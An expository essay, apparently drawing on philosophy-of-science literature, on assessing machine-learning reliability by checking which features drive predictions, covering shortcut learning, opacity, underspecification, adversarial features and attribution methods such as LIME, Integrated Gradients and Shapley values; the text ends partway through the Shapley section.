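# Checking the reasons behind a model's predictions to judge its reliability

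## Predictions, reliability and opacity

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The resulting program, called a model, can sort medical images, filter email or answer questions. Developers usually judge a model by how often it is right on examples they kept out of its training. This measure alone can mislead, because a model may be right for reasons that stop holding once people put it to use. Developers can also check which properties of the input the model's answers depend on, and whether those are the right ones. This is difficult because most modern models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how or why they reach their outputs, even with access to every number inside them.

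### What a held-out score guarantees

Suppose a hospital wants software that picks out the chest X-rays showing pneumonia. Its staff collect several thousand old X-rays, each of which a radiologist has labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The software receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and returns one of the two labels. A feature is any property of the input on which the output may depend, such as the brightness of a single pixel, a cloudy patch in the lower left lung, or a letter printed in the margin. Nobody has to list the features in advance. The software receives the cloudy patch only as a pattern across many pixels.

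Software of this sort is today usually a neural network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) explains how one works. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function that works as a threshold. The last layer produces the label. An algorithm trains the network on labelled images, called the training data. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct labels, expresses the error as a single number and adjusts the weights to reduce that number. The trained model is the network with its final weights, and a prediction is its output for one image, whether or not it concerns the future.

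Before training starts, the staff set aside some of the images, say 1,000, as held-out data, also known as the test set. The share of these images that the finished model labels correctly is its held-out accuracy. The staff need separate images because a sufficiently flexible model can match its training labels without learning anything that carries over to new cases. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical and statistical literature by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes the extreme case, in which a deep network (one with many layers) trained on pure noise fits the noise very well and then fails on fresh samples.

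Held-out images allow a simple calculation. Assume that the 1,000 images are random draws from the same source as the images the model will later receive, and that they played no part in choosing the model. Held-out accuracy is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future images, and Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard results to which Grote and colleagues refer, limits how far off it is likely to be. With $N$ held-out images, the probability that held-out accuracy differs from true accuracy by $\delta$ or more is at most

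$$2e^{-2N\delta^2}.$$

For 1,000 images and a difference of five percentage points, the bound is just under 1.4 per cent. This probability applies to the sampling procedure before anyone draws the images. A hospital could still draw an unrepresentative sample and get a misleading score, although the inequality implies that this is improbable.

Both assumptions are easy to break. If the developers look at the held-out score, adjust the design and look again, the held-out images begin to act as training data and the score becomes too high. Strictly, a test set can be used only once. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, describes a leak that is harder to avoid. Developers who have read earlier papers on a public dataset may design their model in light of those results, so the dataset influences the model before training begins. This is a practical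 concern because much of the research on deep networks has relied on the same few datasets.

The assumption of a common source fails whenever conditions change. A second hospital may have other machines, older patients and a different mix of diseases. A difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift, and the inequality above is not guaranteed to hold under one. A shift can also happen within the same place. Grote and colleagues cite the virus behind COVID-19, which mutated so that many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value. Sometimes the model's own predictions cause the shift, as when epidemic forecasts inform the decision to lift a lockdown, which then alters the epidemic.

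The letter in the margin could come from a portable X-ray machine that the first hospital uses for patients too ill to leave their beds. Very ill patients have pneumonia more often than others, so the letter predicts pneumonia. This holds in both the training images and the held-out ones, since both come from the same hospital. A model that relies on the letter will therefore score well on the held-out images but perform worse at a hospital whose machines print nothing. A feature that predicts the answer in the development data but has no stable connection to it is called a shortcut. The hospital is invented, but Grote and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a similar case, the classification of disease from annotations on the margins of medical images.

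Classifiers commonly attach a confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to each label. Scorzato reviews evidence that this number is a poor guide to error, because classifiers tend to become more overconfident the further an input lies from the training data. Researchers have also changed images in ways no human eye can detect and obtained wrong labels with a confidence above 99 per cent.

The hospital needs a reliable model, meaning one that is accurate enough, often enough, under the conditions in which the hospital will use it. How accurate is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accuracy on held-out data is good evidence of reliability when the conditions of use match those of development, but its value as evidence is uncertain when they differ.

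### Four ways of assessing reliability

Grote and colleagues sort the work on reliability into four approaches. One of them, statistical guarantees, includes the calculation with held-out images. The same theory can sometimes bound a model's error from the training data alone, provided that training searches a class of functions with limited capacity. Capacity is, roughly, how much the best fit changes when the data change a little. Moving one data point hardly changes a straight line fitted to the data, but it may change a polynomial of degree five a lot. Deep learning commonly searches classes with unbounded capacity, so the theory doesn't help there and the model's error has to be estimated from the held-out score.

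Robustness tests check how a model performs under changed conditions. The hospital could try the model on X-rays from other cities or other machines and measure how far its accuracy falls. Such tests reveal weaknesses only under the changes that somebody thought of trying. A model is also robust only to a particular change, within a range that one can reasonably expect, and up to a loss of accuracy that the users can tolerate.

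Some safeguards come from the way people use a model's output. A radiologist looks at the same X-ray as the software, knows the patient's history and can overrule it. The hospital can record the software's successes and failures, and researchers can run a clinical trial to find out whether doctors make better decisions with it than without it. Some philosophers hold that such safeguards, together with testing, can justify trust in a model that nobody understands, a view called computational reliabilism.

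The remaining approach is to evaluate the model's internal decision process, which includes checking the reasons behind its predictions. A reason here is anything the output depends on, whether a feature of the input or a step inside the model, even if it is a poor basis for the prediction. If the X-ray model responds to the letter, then the letter is its reason. A hospital could not discover this from scores on its own held-out images, but it can by checking the model's reasons, and it can then act before the model is used on patients elsewhere.

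### Why possession of the weights is not enough

The hospital's engineers have the trained model on their own computers, so they can print every weight and recompute the label for any X-ray step by step. It seems odd that they still don't know the reasons for the label.

Neural networks are opaque partly because of their size. Reading ten million weights at one per second, day and night, would take almost four months, and many networks are far larger. Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even if each step of a program can be inspected in principle, inspecting a long enough program would take longer than a human lifetime, so the program is opaque in practice.

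Even unlimited time would not solve this problem, however. Creel observes that, with the image and the weights, one can trace the response of every neuron and arrive at the right classification without learning why the network classified the image as it did, or how much each neuron contributed. The trace would end with the fact that one sum in the last layer was larger than another, which is correct but of no use to a radiologist.

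A single weight in a network does not correspond to anything a radiologist has a word for. On a paper score sheet that adds two points for fever and one for age over 65, each number belongs to something with a name, and a doctor can dispute it. A weight deep inside a network links one neuron to another, and its effect on the label depends on the weights before and after it. Its position is also arbitrary. If engineers swap two neurons within a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), along with their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. A feature such as "cloudy patch" or "letter in the margin" may be spread across many weights, with nothing to identify it. Creel quotes a description of this problem as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale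 reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

### Kinds of opacity

That description comes from Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, which distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company or a state may keep an algorithm secret. The people who face it may lack the technical training to understand it. Or the opacity may arise from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and education or expert help addresses a lack of training, but neither would help the hospital's engineers, who have both the model and the expertise. COMPAS, a program that United States courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, is an example of the first kind without the third. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, class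 it as a black box because it is proprietary, while its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow.

To describe the opacity that remains even for experts, philosophers commonly start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Studying the process may remove the first kind of opacity but not the second. A large neural network is plausibly essentially opaque to every human being.

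The word "all" makes this a demanding standard. Suppose an engineer covers the letter on a hundred X-rays and the model's labels change for most of them. By Humphreys's definition, the model is as opaque as before, because countless relevant elements remain unknown. Yet the engineer now knows enough to keep the model out of other hospitals. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which suits this case better because inspection can be useful even if most of the process remains unknown.

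Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Without it, scientists could hardly discover that cosmic rays had flipped bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, since the code would look faultless. A person can have one kind of transparency without the others. The X-ray engineers may understand their code perfectly and still not know the rules that the trained network follows, which is the functional knowledge they would need to judge its reasons.

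A neural network involves two algorithms, one that adjusts the weights during training and one that the trained weights embody, and people can fail to understand either. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the trained model encodes, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights develop during training. Designers may still not understand the training process despite having full access to it. Stein and Raidl's explanation is that training is sensitive to its starting weights and data, and that the weight updates involve feedback. They argue that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn.

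They also expect that a better understanding of training would help to explain predictions. The hospital does not have to wait for this to investigate whether the letter in the margin drives the labels. The engineers can change the X-rays and watch the finished model's output, even if nobody can say why the model learned to use the letter.

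## Why the features behind a prediction bear on reliability

The case for inspecting the features behind a model's predictions is short enough to write out in full.

1. A model that relies on a shortcut can score as well on held-out data as a model that relies on a stable feature, and sometimes better.
2. When conditions change so that the shortcut no longer goes with the right answer, the model that relies on it loses accuracy, while a model that relies on the stable feature does not.
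3. Anyone who knows which features a model relies on therefore knows something about its accuracy under new conditions that the held-out score does not contain.

Grote and colleagues call inspection "one central, if not necessary" way of assessing a model's reliability. This could mean that inspection is central and perhaps even necessary, or that it is central but not necessary. The premises support only the second, weaker reading. They imply that inspection adds information. For instance, a robustness test at a second hospital would reveal a fall in accuracy but not its cause. But the premises leave open whether other methods could provide the same information. They also assume that somebody can tell a shortcut from a stable feature, and most objections to the argument begin by questioning that assumption.

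### A worked example

Suppose a hospital develops two models that detect a lung disease on X-rays. Its specialist clinic, where most patients have the disease, prints a tag on every image. The presence or absence of the tag matches the diagnosis in 95 per cent of the development data. Model A relies on the tag, while Model B relies on the lung lesion the disease causes and is right 90 per cent of the time at every hospital.

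On held-out images A scores 95 per cent and B scores 90, so a hospital that goes by the score will choose A. Collecting more held-out images would only strengthen this choice, because A is the better model for patients from this source. But at a site where the tag means something else and agrees with the diagnosis half the time, A scores 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin, and B still scores 90.

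If $q$ is the share of X-rays at a site on which the tag agrees with the diagnosis, A's accuracy at that site is simply $q$. The two models break even at $q = 0.9$. If one model has to serve both hospitals, and a share $p$ of the patients comes from the second, A's overall accuracy is

$$0.95(1-p) + 0.50p = 0.95 - 0.45p,$$

which drops below B's once more than one patient in nine comes from the second hospital.

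Knowing that A follows the tag therefore lets the second hospital judge the model's reliability by checking how the tag is used there, which is easier than predicting the model's behavior directly. The hospital can compare its own tags with its own diagnoses or ask the radiographers what the tag is for.

One might hope that a model with access to both features would combine them sensibly. Suppose that half the patients have the disease, and that the tag and the lesion mislead independently and equally often for ill and healthy patients. When the two disagree, the probability that the tag is right is

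$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68.$$

The most accurate rule for labelling the development data therefore always follows the tag and ignores the lesion. An algorithm that minimises error on these data will tend to produce model A even if it can detect the lesion.

### The newsgroup experiment

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) report a reversal of this kind in real data. They trained a classifier to sort messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" by the words in them. It correctly classified 94.0 per cent of held-out messages, but explanations of its predictions pointed to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. Much of the problem came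 from the message headers, but deleting them didn't solve it, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

For comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such features from the data by hand and trained the same type of classifier on the cleaned data. They tested both classifiers on 819 web pages about each of the two topics.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
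|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

With equal numbers of pages in each class, guessing would have been right half the time, so the original classifier had learned little that carried over. The cleaned classifier was better but still did poorly, losing almost 20 points. This suggests that the cleaning left other unstable features in place, or that web pages differ from messages in ways unrelated to shortcuts.

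The experiment then tested whether explanations would help people choose the better classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side, for six documents with up to six words each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME, an algorithm that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, or a simpler method. Ribeiro and colleagues also varied how they selected the documents, with 100 participants for each combination of explanation method and selection method. In every combination, the workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier, which they would have rejected based on held-out accuracy.

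In a follow-up, workers marked words that they thought the original classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took just under eleven minutes of work, the resulting classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. This supports the argument more directly than the choice between two finished classifiers, because the researchers changed only the words available to the classifier and its accuracy on the web pages went up.

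Both results depend on how easy these shortcuts were to recognise. Almost anyone can see that the word "Posting" is irrelevant to whether a text is about atheism. A worker looking at a list of blood values would have found a shortcut much harder to recognise.

### Equally accurate models that differ

In the worked example, the wrong model had the better held-out score. If the tag had agreed with the diagnosis in 90 per cent of the development data, the models would have tied. Ribeiro and colleagues created such ties on purpose. They added ten artificial features that were associated with the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Then they kept training pairs of models until a pair had validation accuracies within 0.1 per cent of each other and test accuracies at least 5 per cent apart.

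Models can also tie in accuracy without anyone arranging it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so the two versions fit the first weeks equally well. But if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the first version predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the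 peak, and the second predicts under 5 per cent.

Large neural networks have millions of unknowns, which leaves far more room for such ties. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was little guide to its score on the pixelated ones. Most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies, though, since they lost 56 points on average and differed by only a few.

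A second experiment shows more directly how the choice of features matters. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that researchers sort them into clusters and use one variant from each, and each model used a different set of representatives. The models were about equally accurate on British test data, which resembled the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on data from non-British people, and the rank correlation between their accuracy on the two datasets was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

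How much a model relies on a particular shortcut can also vary from one training run to the next. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate how similar two sentences are. The copies' ratings agreed about equally well with human ratings. The researchers then compared how similar each copy rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In one copy, the difference between the two ratings correlated strongly with the share of women in the profession. In another copy, which differed only in its random seeds, the correlation was much weaker.

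Underspecification and the failure of model A call for different remedies. When a tag is more predictive than the lesion, every training run tends towards the same faulty model, and avoiding that model lowers held-out accuracy. When a procedure is underspecified, there may be a model that relies on stable features and is just as accurate on held-out data, but the procedure doesn't favour it over the others. Information about features is especially useful here because it can help choose between equally accurate models. Each model's features have to be checked separately, since the findings for one model may not hold for another trained by the same procedure, or for the same model after retraining.

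### Which features are wrong

Stable features are often causally connected to the answer, but they need not be. The disease produces the lesion, whereas the tag depends on how one hospital labels its images. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background. Water does not make a bird a gull, but gulls are usually near it, so the classifier could be very reliable in the wild, though it would do badly in a zoo. Reliability depends on whether the connection between feature and answer will hold where the model is used, and a connection that is not causal may hold for a long time.

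So whether a model should rely on a feature depends on where the model will be used. If the first hospital keeps its tagging practice and never passes the model on, A is the better model by five points. Rejecting it because of the tag would make the hospital's diagnoses worse, at least until the tagging practice changed. In less obvious cases, even an expert may not know how to judge a feature. Grote and colleagues observe that people often have only incomplete causal knowledge of a field, which makes it hard to tell whether relying on a given statistical relationship makes a model more or less robust.

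Some predictive features are also invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to explain why imperceptible changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong label. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image $x$, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it is correlated with the correct label,

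$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an opponent has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make the feature evidence against the correct label. Ordinary training minimises error without distinguishing between robust and non-robust features.

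To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a new class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". They trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new classifier should have done no better than chance, about 10 per cent. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for a classifier trained normally.

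Some visible information might have leaked into the random version. A stricter version used a fixed rule to choose each picture's new class from its old one, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as ships. The features people can see then consistently pointed to the wrong class, but the new classifier still scored 43.7 per cent on ordinary pictures.

Later work qualifies this explanation, but the problem remains. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal (2026)* accepts that models can learn non-robust features but argues that some imperceptible changes instead exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)* argues that some non-robust features may be more interpretable than they look, because small patterns that seem meaningless by themselves can be entangled with patterns people recognise. Other small patterns are artefacts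 of the dataset.

An inspector who dismisses every feature that makes no sense to them may be dismissing real information. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that as long as a model relies on such features, nobody can expect an explanation to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. The experiment's test pictures came from the same collection as the pictures the researchers altered, so the results show that these features predict under those conditions, but not whether they would still do so with another camera.

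Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, proposes a category called the artefact, which lies between real signal and random noise. Lens flare, for example, carries information about where the light sources in a scene are, but it is partly a product of the lens. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through a certain forest on sunny days, probably because of light flickering through the trees. The shimmering in his vision predicted his location perfectly, but it was not a property of the forest. A feature that a network picks up may also be an artefact, and a model that relied on it could lose accuracy if the apparatus that produced the artefact changed.

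A feature may also be a real property that people cannot perceive, just as most people cannot see some plumage colours that birds can. Buckner's more consequential example is protein folding, where the first version of AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that it may have succeeded by using patterns spread across the whole protein chain that no human can grasp. If so, restricting the network to features that biologists understand would have made its predictions worse.

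Buckner suggests two ways of distinguishing artefacts from real features. One is to analyse the same data with quite different methods and see whether the feature turns up again. The other is to intervene and see what changes. Migraine medication would remove the shimmering someone sees over a forest without changing the forest, whereas changing a real determinant of a protein's shape should change the shape. Both tests can be applied to features that nobody understands, which is their advantage over asking people whether a feature looks right. But Buckner also thinks that what counts as an artefact depends partly on purpose. For example, the director of a *Star Trek* film wanted the lens flares in it, so for his purposes they were not artefacts.

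### Why the right features are not enough

Checking a model's features can give stronger evidence that it is unreliable than that it is reliable. A single unstable feature can ruin a model's accuracy at a new site if it has enough influence on the output, whereas finding no unstable features rules out only one cause of failure. Vandenburgh describes a model that separates Covid patients from healthy people but labels patients with SARS, a related disease, as having Covid. Such a model could rely only on the patient's lungs and so pass an inspection of its features. At a hospital with as many SARS patients as Covid patients, half of its Covid diagnoses could be wrong. Likewise, the hospital has to test model B to establish that it is right 90 per cent of the time, because knowing that B follows the lesion isn't enough.

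Even the evidence against a model can mislead. In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a model has to report whether $x$ is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant input $y$, again 0 or 1. It computes

$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and reports 1 if $z$ is greater than 0.5. When $x$ is 0, $z$ is 0. When $x$ is 1, $z$ is either 1 or 1.3. The model is always right, although $y$ enters the calculation and an explanation could reasonably list it among the reasons for the output. What would count against the model is a case in which changing $y$ changed the answer, and there is none.

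Vandenburgh nevertheless thinks that the right features matter even if a model never loses accuracy. On his view, a model deserves trust only if its users can know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires more than being right most of the time. A person who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief and ordinarily good grounds for it, but does not know the time, because the clock would also have shown 8:14 a minute later. The belief lacks what philosophers call safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. The gull classifier's outputs lack it too. The classifier would still output "gull" for a warbler in front of the same water, so a user who gets the correct answer for a real gull doesn't know that it is one. Vandenburgh therefore holds that a model can provide knowledge only if it registers the right features.

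Defenders of a purely reliability-based standard reply that a strange explanation matters only if it leads to errors in use. This is reasonable for a hospital deciding between A and B, which wants to avoid such errors. But a model can have high overall accuracy and still never detect what it was built to detect. If 2 per cent of people tested have a disease, a model that never reports it is right for 98 per cent of patients, at every site where the disease is equally rare, and misses everyone who has it. Counting missed cases separately would reveal this failure without any inspection of the model's features, but it would not reveal the gull classifier's flaw until the classifier was given a photograph of a warbler by the water.

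## How the features behind a prediction are identified

A hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on a printed tag can choose among several kinds of method. Most are post hoc, meaning they explain a prediction after training has finished and leave the model unchanged. Many return a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. The scores depend on the method as well as the model.

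Suppose a model estimates the probability of a lung disease from a lesion $L$ and a tag $T$. Each is 1 if it appears on the X-ray and 0 if it does not, and the model computes

$$f(L,T) = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.3T + 0.3LT.$$

The output is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with the lesion alone, 0.4 with the tag alone and 0.9 with both. The last term adds 0.3 only when the two occur together. The hospital wants to know how much of the 0.9 comes from the tag in an X-ray that shows both.

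### Changing the input

The most direct method is an intervention: changing a feature and observing whether the output changes. Erasing the tag lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6. Erasing the lesion instead lowers it to 0.4, a drop of 0.5. The two drops add up to 1.1, more than the whole output, because the 0.3 that depends on the combination disappears in both cases, so the sum counts it twice.

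Engineers can't simply add or remove a lesion in a real X-ray, so they often cover part of the image instead. In a method called occlusion, they slide a grey patch across the image, run the model at each position and record how far the output falls. They use these drops to map the regions that most affect the output. Occlusion only requires submitting inputs and reading outputs, so it also works on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

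The user has to choose the size of the patch and what to fill it with. A small patch may leave enough of a lesion visible for the model to recognise it, while a large one may cover both the tag and the shoulder. If the patch is a grey square, which did not appear in the training images, the square itself may cause part of the fall in the model's output. The plain background of the film would be a better replacement for a printed tag.

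Removing one feature at a time can also miss redundant features. If the clinic prints its tag in two corners and the model needs only one, erasing either tag alone doesn't change the prediction, so both score zero. The engineer would have to erase both to discover that the model relies on them.

Interventions can add features too. Pasting the tag onto an X-ray without a lesion raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4, but pasting it onto one with a lesion raises it from 0.3 to 0.9. No single number can give the tag's effect in both cases. Four runs of the model cover every combination of two features, but 20 features have more than a million combinations, so some summary is unavoidable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove limits on what some popular summaries can reveal. They find that querying the model many times can work better for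 a well-defined question, such as whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the prediction.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the two methods that produced the explanations in the newsgroup experiment. It removes many randomly chosen features at once and summarises the results with a simple model that holds only near the prediction being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following steps.

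1. The user chooses units that people can understand. For text these are words. For images they are super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros, written $z'$, records which units are present.
2. The algorithm makes altered copies of the input. For each copy it picks at random how many units to keep, then which ones, and deletes the other words or greys out the other patches.
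3. It runs the model on every altered copy $z$ and records the output $f(z)$.
4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original input $x$, namely $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls.
5. It fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs, using at most $K$ units. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

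In symbols, the explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where the sum measures how badly $g$ imitates the model near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Here the penalty is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ units, and zero otherwise. Solving this exactly would take too long. LIME therefore selects $K$ units with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

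Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph in which Google's Inception network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The patches that LIME selected for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable. The explanation took about ten minutes to compute at the time. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, but the user must choose the units, the distance, the width, the number of copies and $K$.

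The width can change the coefficients a great deal. In the lesion and tag example, suppose the fit uses each of the four possible versions of the X-ray once. If they all have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.35 for the lesion and 0.45 for the tag. If the weight halves with each feature removed, they are 0.40 and 0.50. As the width shrinks towards zero, they approach 0.5 and 0.6, the same values as for removing one feature at a time. The fit is also imperfect because a linear model has no term for the combination of lesion and tag. With the halving weights, it gives 0.87 for the original X-ray instead of 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

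One explanation says little about a whole model, and nobody has time to read thousands. LIME therefore comes with a procedure for choosing which predictions to show. It first explains every prediction in a collection and stores the results in a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$. For text, the overall importance of feature $j$ is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}.$$

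The user chooses the number of predictions to inspect, $B$. The procedure then searches for $B$ predictions whose explanations together cover features with the greatest total importance, counting each feature only once. If one explanation already contains the word "Posting", a second one that contains nothing else adds no coverage. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the procedure repeatedly adds the prediction that increases coverage the most. This guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. In the newsgroup experiment, the workers were much better at picking the right classifier when they saw documents chosen this way than when they saw random ones.

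### Gradients and relevance propagation

Engineers who have the network's weights can also calculate how the output responds to very small changes. The gradient of the output,

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right),$$

gives the rate of change for each feature while the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network produces it for every pixel, which makes it one of the cheapest methods. The user need not choose a baseline, but must say which output to explain, such as the score for one particular disease.

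The gradient can be computed for the example if $L$ and $T$ vary continuously, so that 0.5 means a faint lesion or a half-printed tag. The derivative with respect to $L$ is $0.2 + 0.3T$, which is 0.5 when the tag is present. The derivative with respect to $T$ is $0.3 + 0.3L$, which is 0.6 when the lesion is present. These values equal the effects of removing each feature, but only because the output is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. In a deep network, changing a feature very slightly can have quite a different effect from removing it completely.

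The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat and the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

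$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled from the baseline to the input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The user needs access to the model's gradients and must choose the baseline and the number of steps.

In the example, take an X-ray with neither lesion nor tag as the baseline. At fraction $\alpha$ both features have the value $\alpha$, so the scores are

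$$\mathrm{IG}_L = \int_0^1 (0.2 + 0.3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.35, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_T = \int_0^1 (0.3 + 0.3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.45.$$

They sum to 0.8, exactly the difference between the output for this X-ray, 0.9, and the output for the baseline, 0.1. This property is completeness. An attribution method with scores $\phi_i$ is complete if

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. A score of 0.45 for the tag means that the tag accounts for 45 percentage points of a total change of 80. Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 do not divide up the change in this way, because they add up to 1.1 rather than 0.8, though each correctly gives the effect of removing one feature.

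Integrated Gradients could have followed another route. If the tag appears first and the lesion second, the tag receives 0.3 and the lesion 0.5. In the opposite order, the tag receives 0.6 and the lesion 0.2. Every route gives the same total but divides it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

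Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Under its basic rule, each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its input. A neuron with a share of 0.9 that received 2 from one input and 1 from another passes 0.6 to the first and 0.3 to the second. The shares add up to the same total at every layer, down to the pixels. The engineer needs the weights and the neurons' responses, and has to choose among several variants of the rule, some of which avoid division by numbers close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can assign different scores in two networks that compute the same function, so the scores partly reflect the network's implementation.

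### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the output when it joins. A feature's score is its average change over all the orders. Written out for $M$ features, with $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present,

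$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

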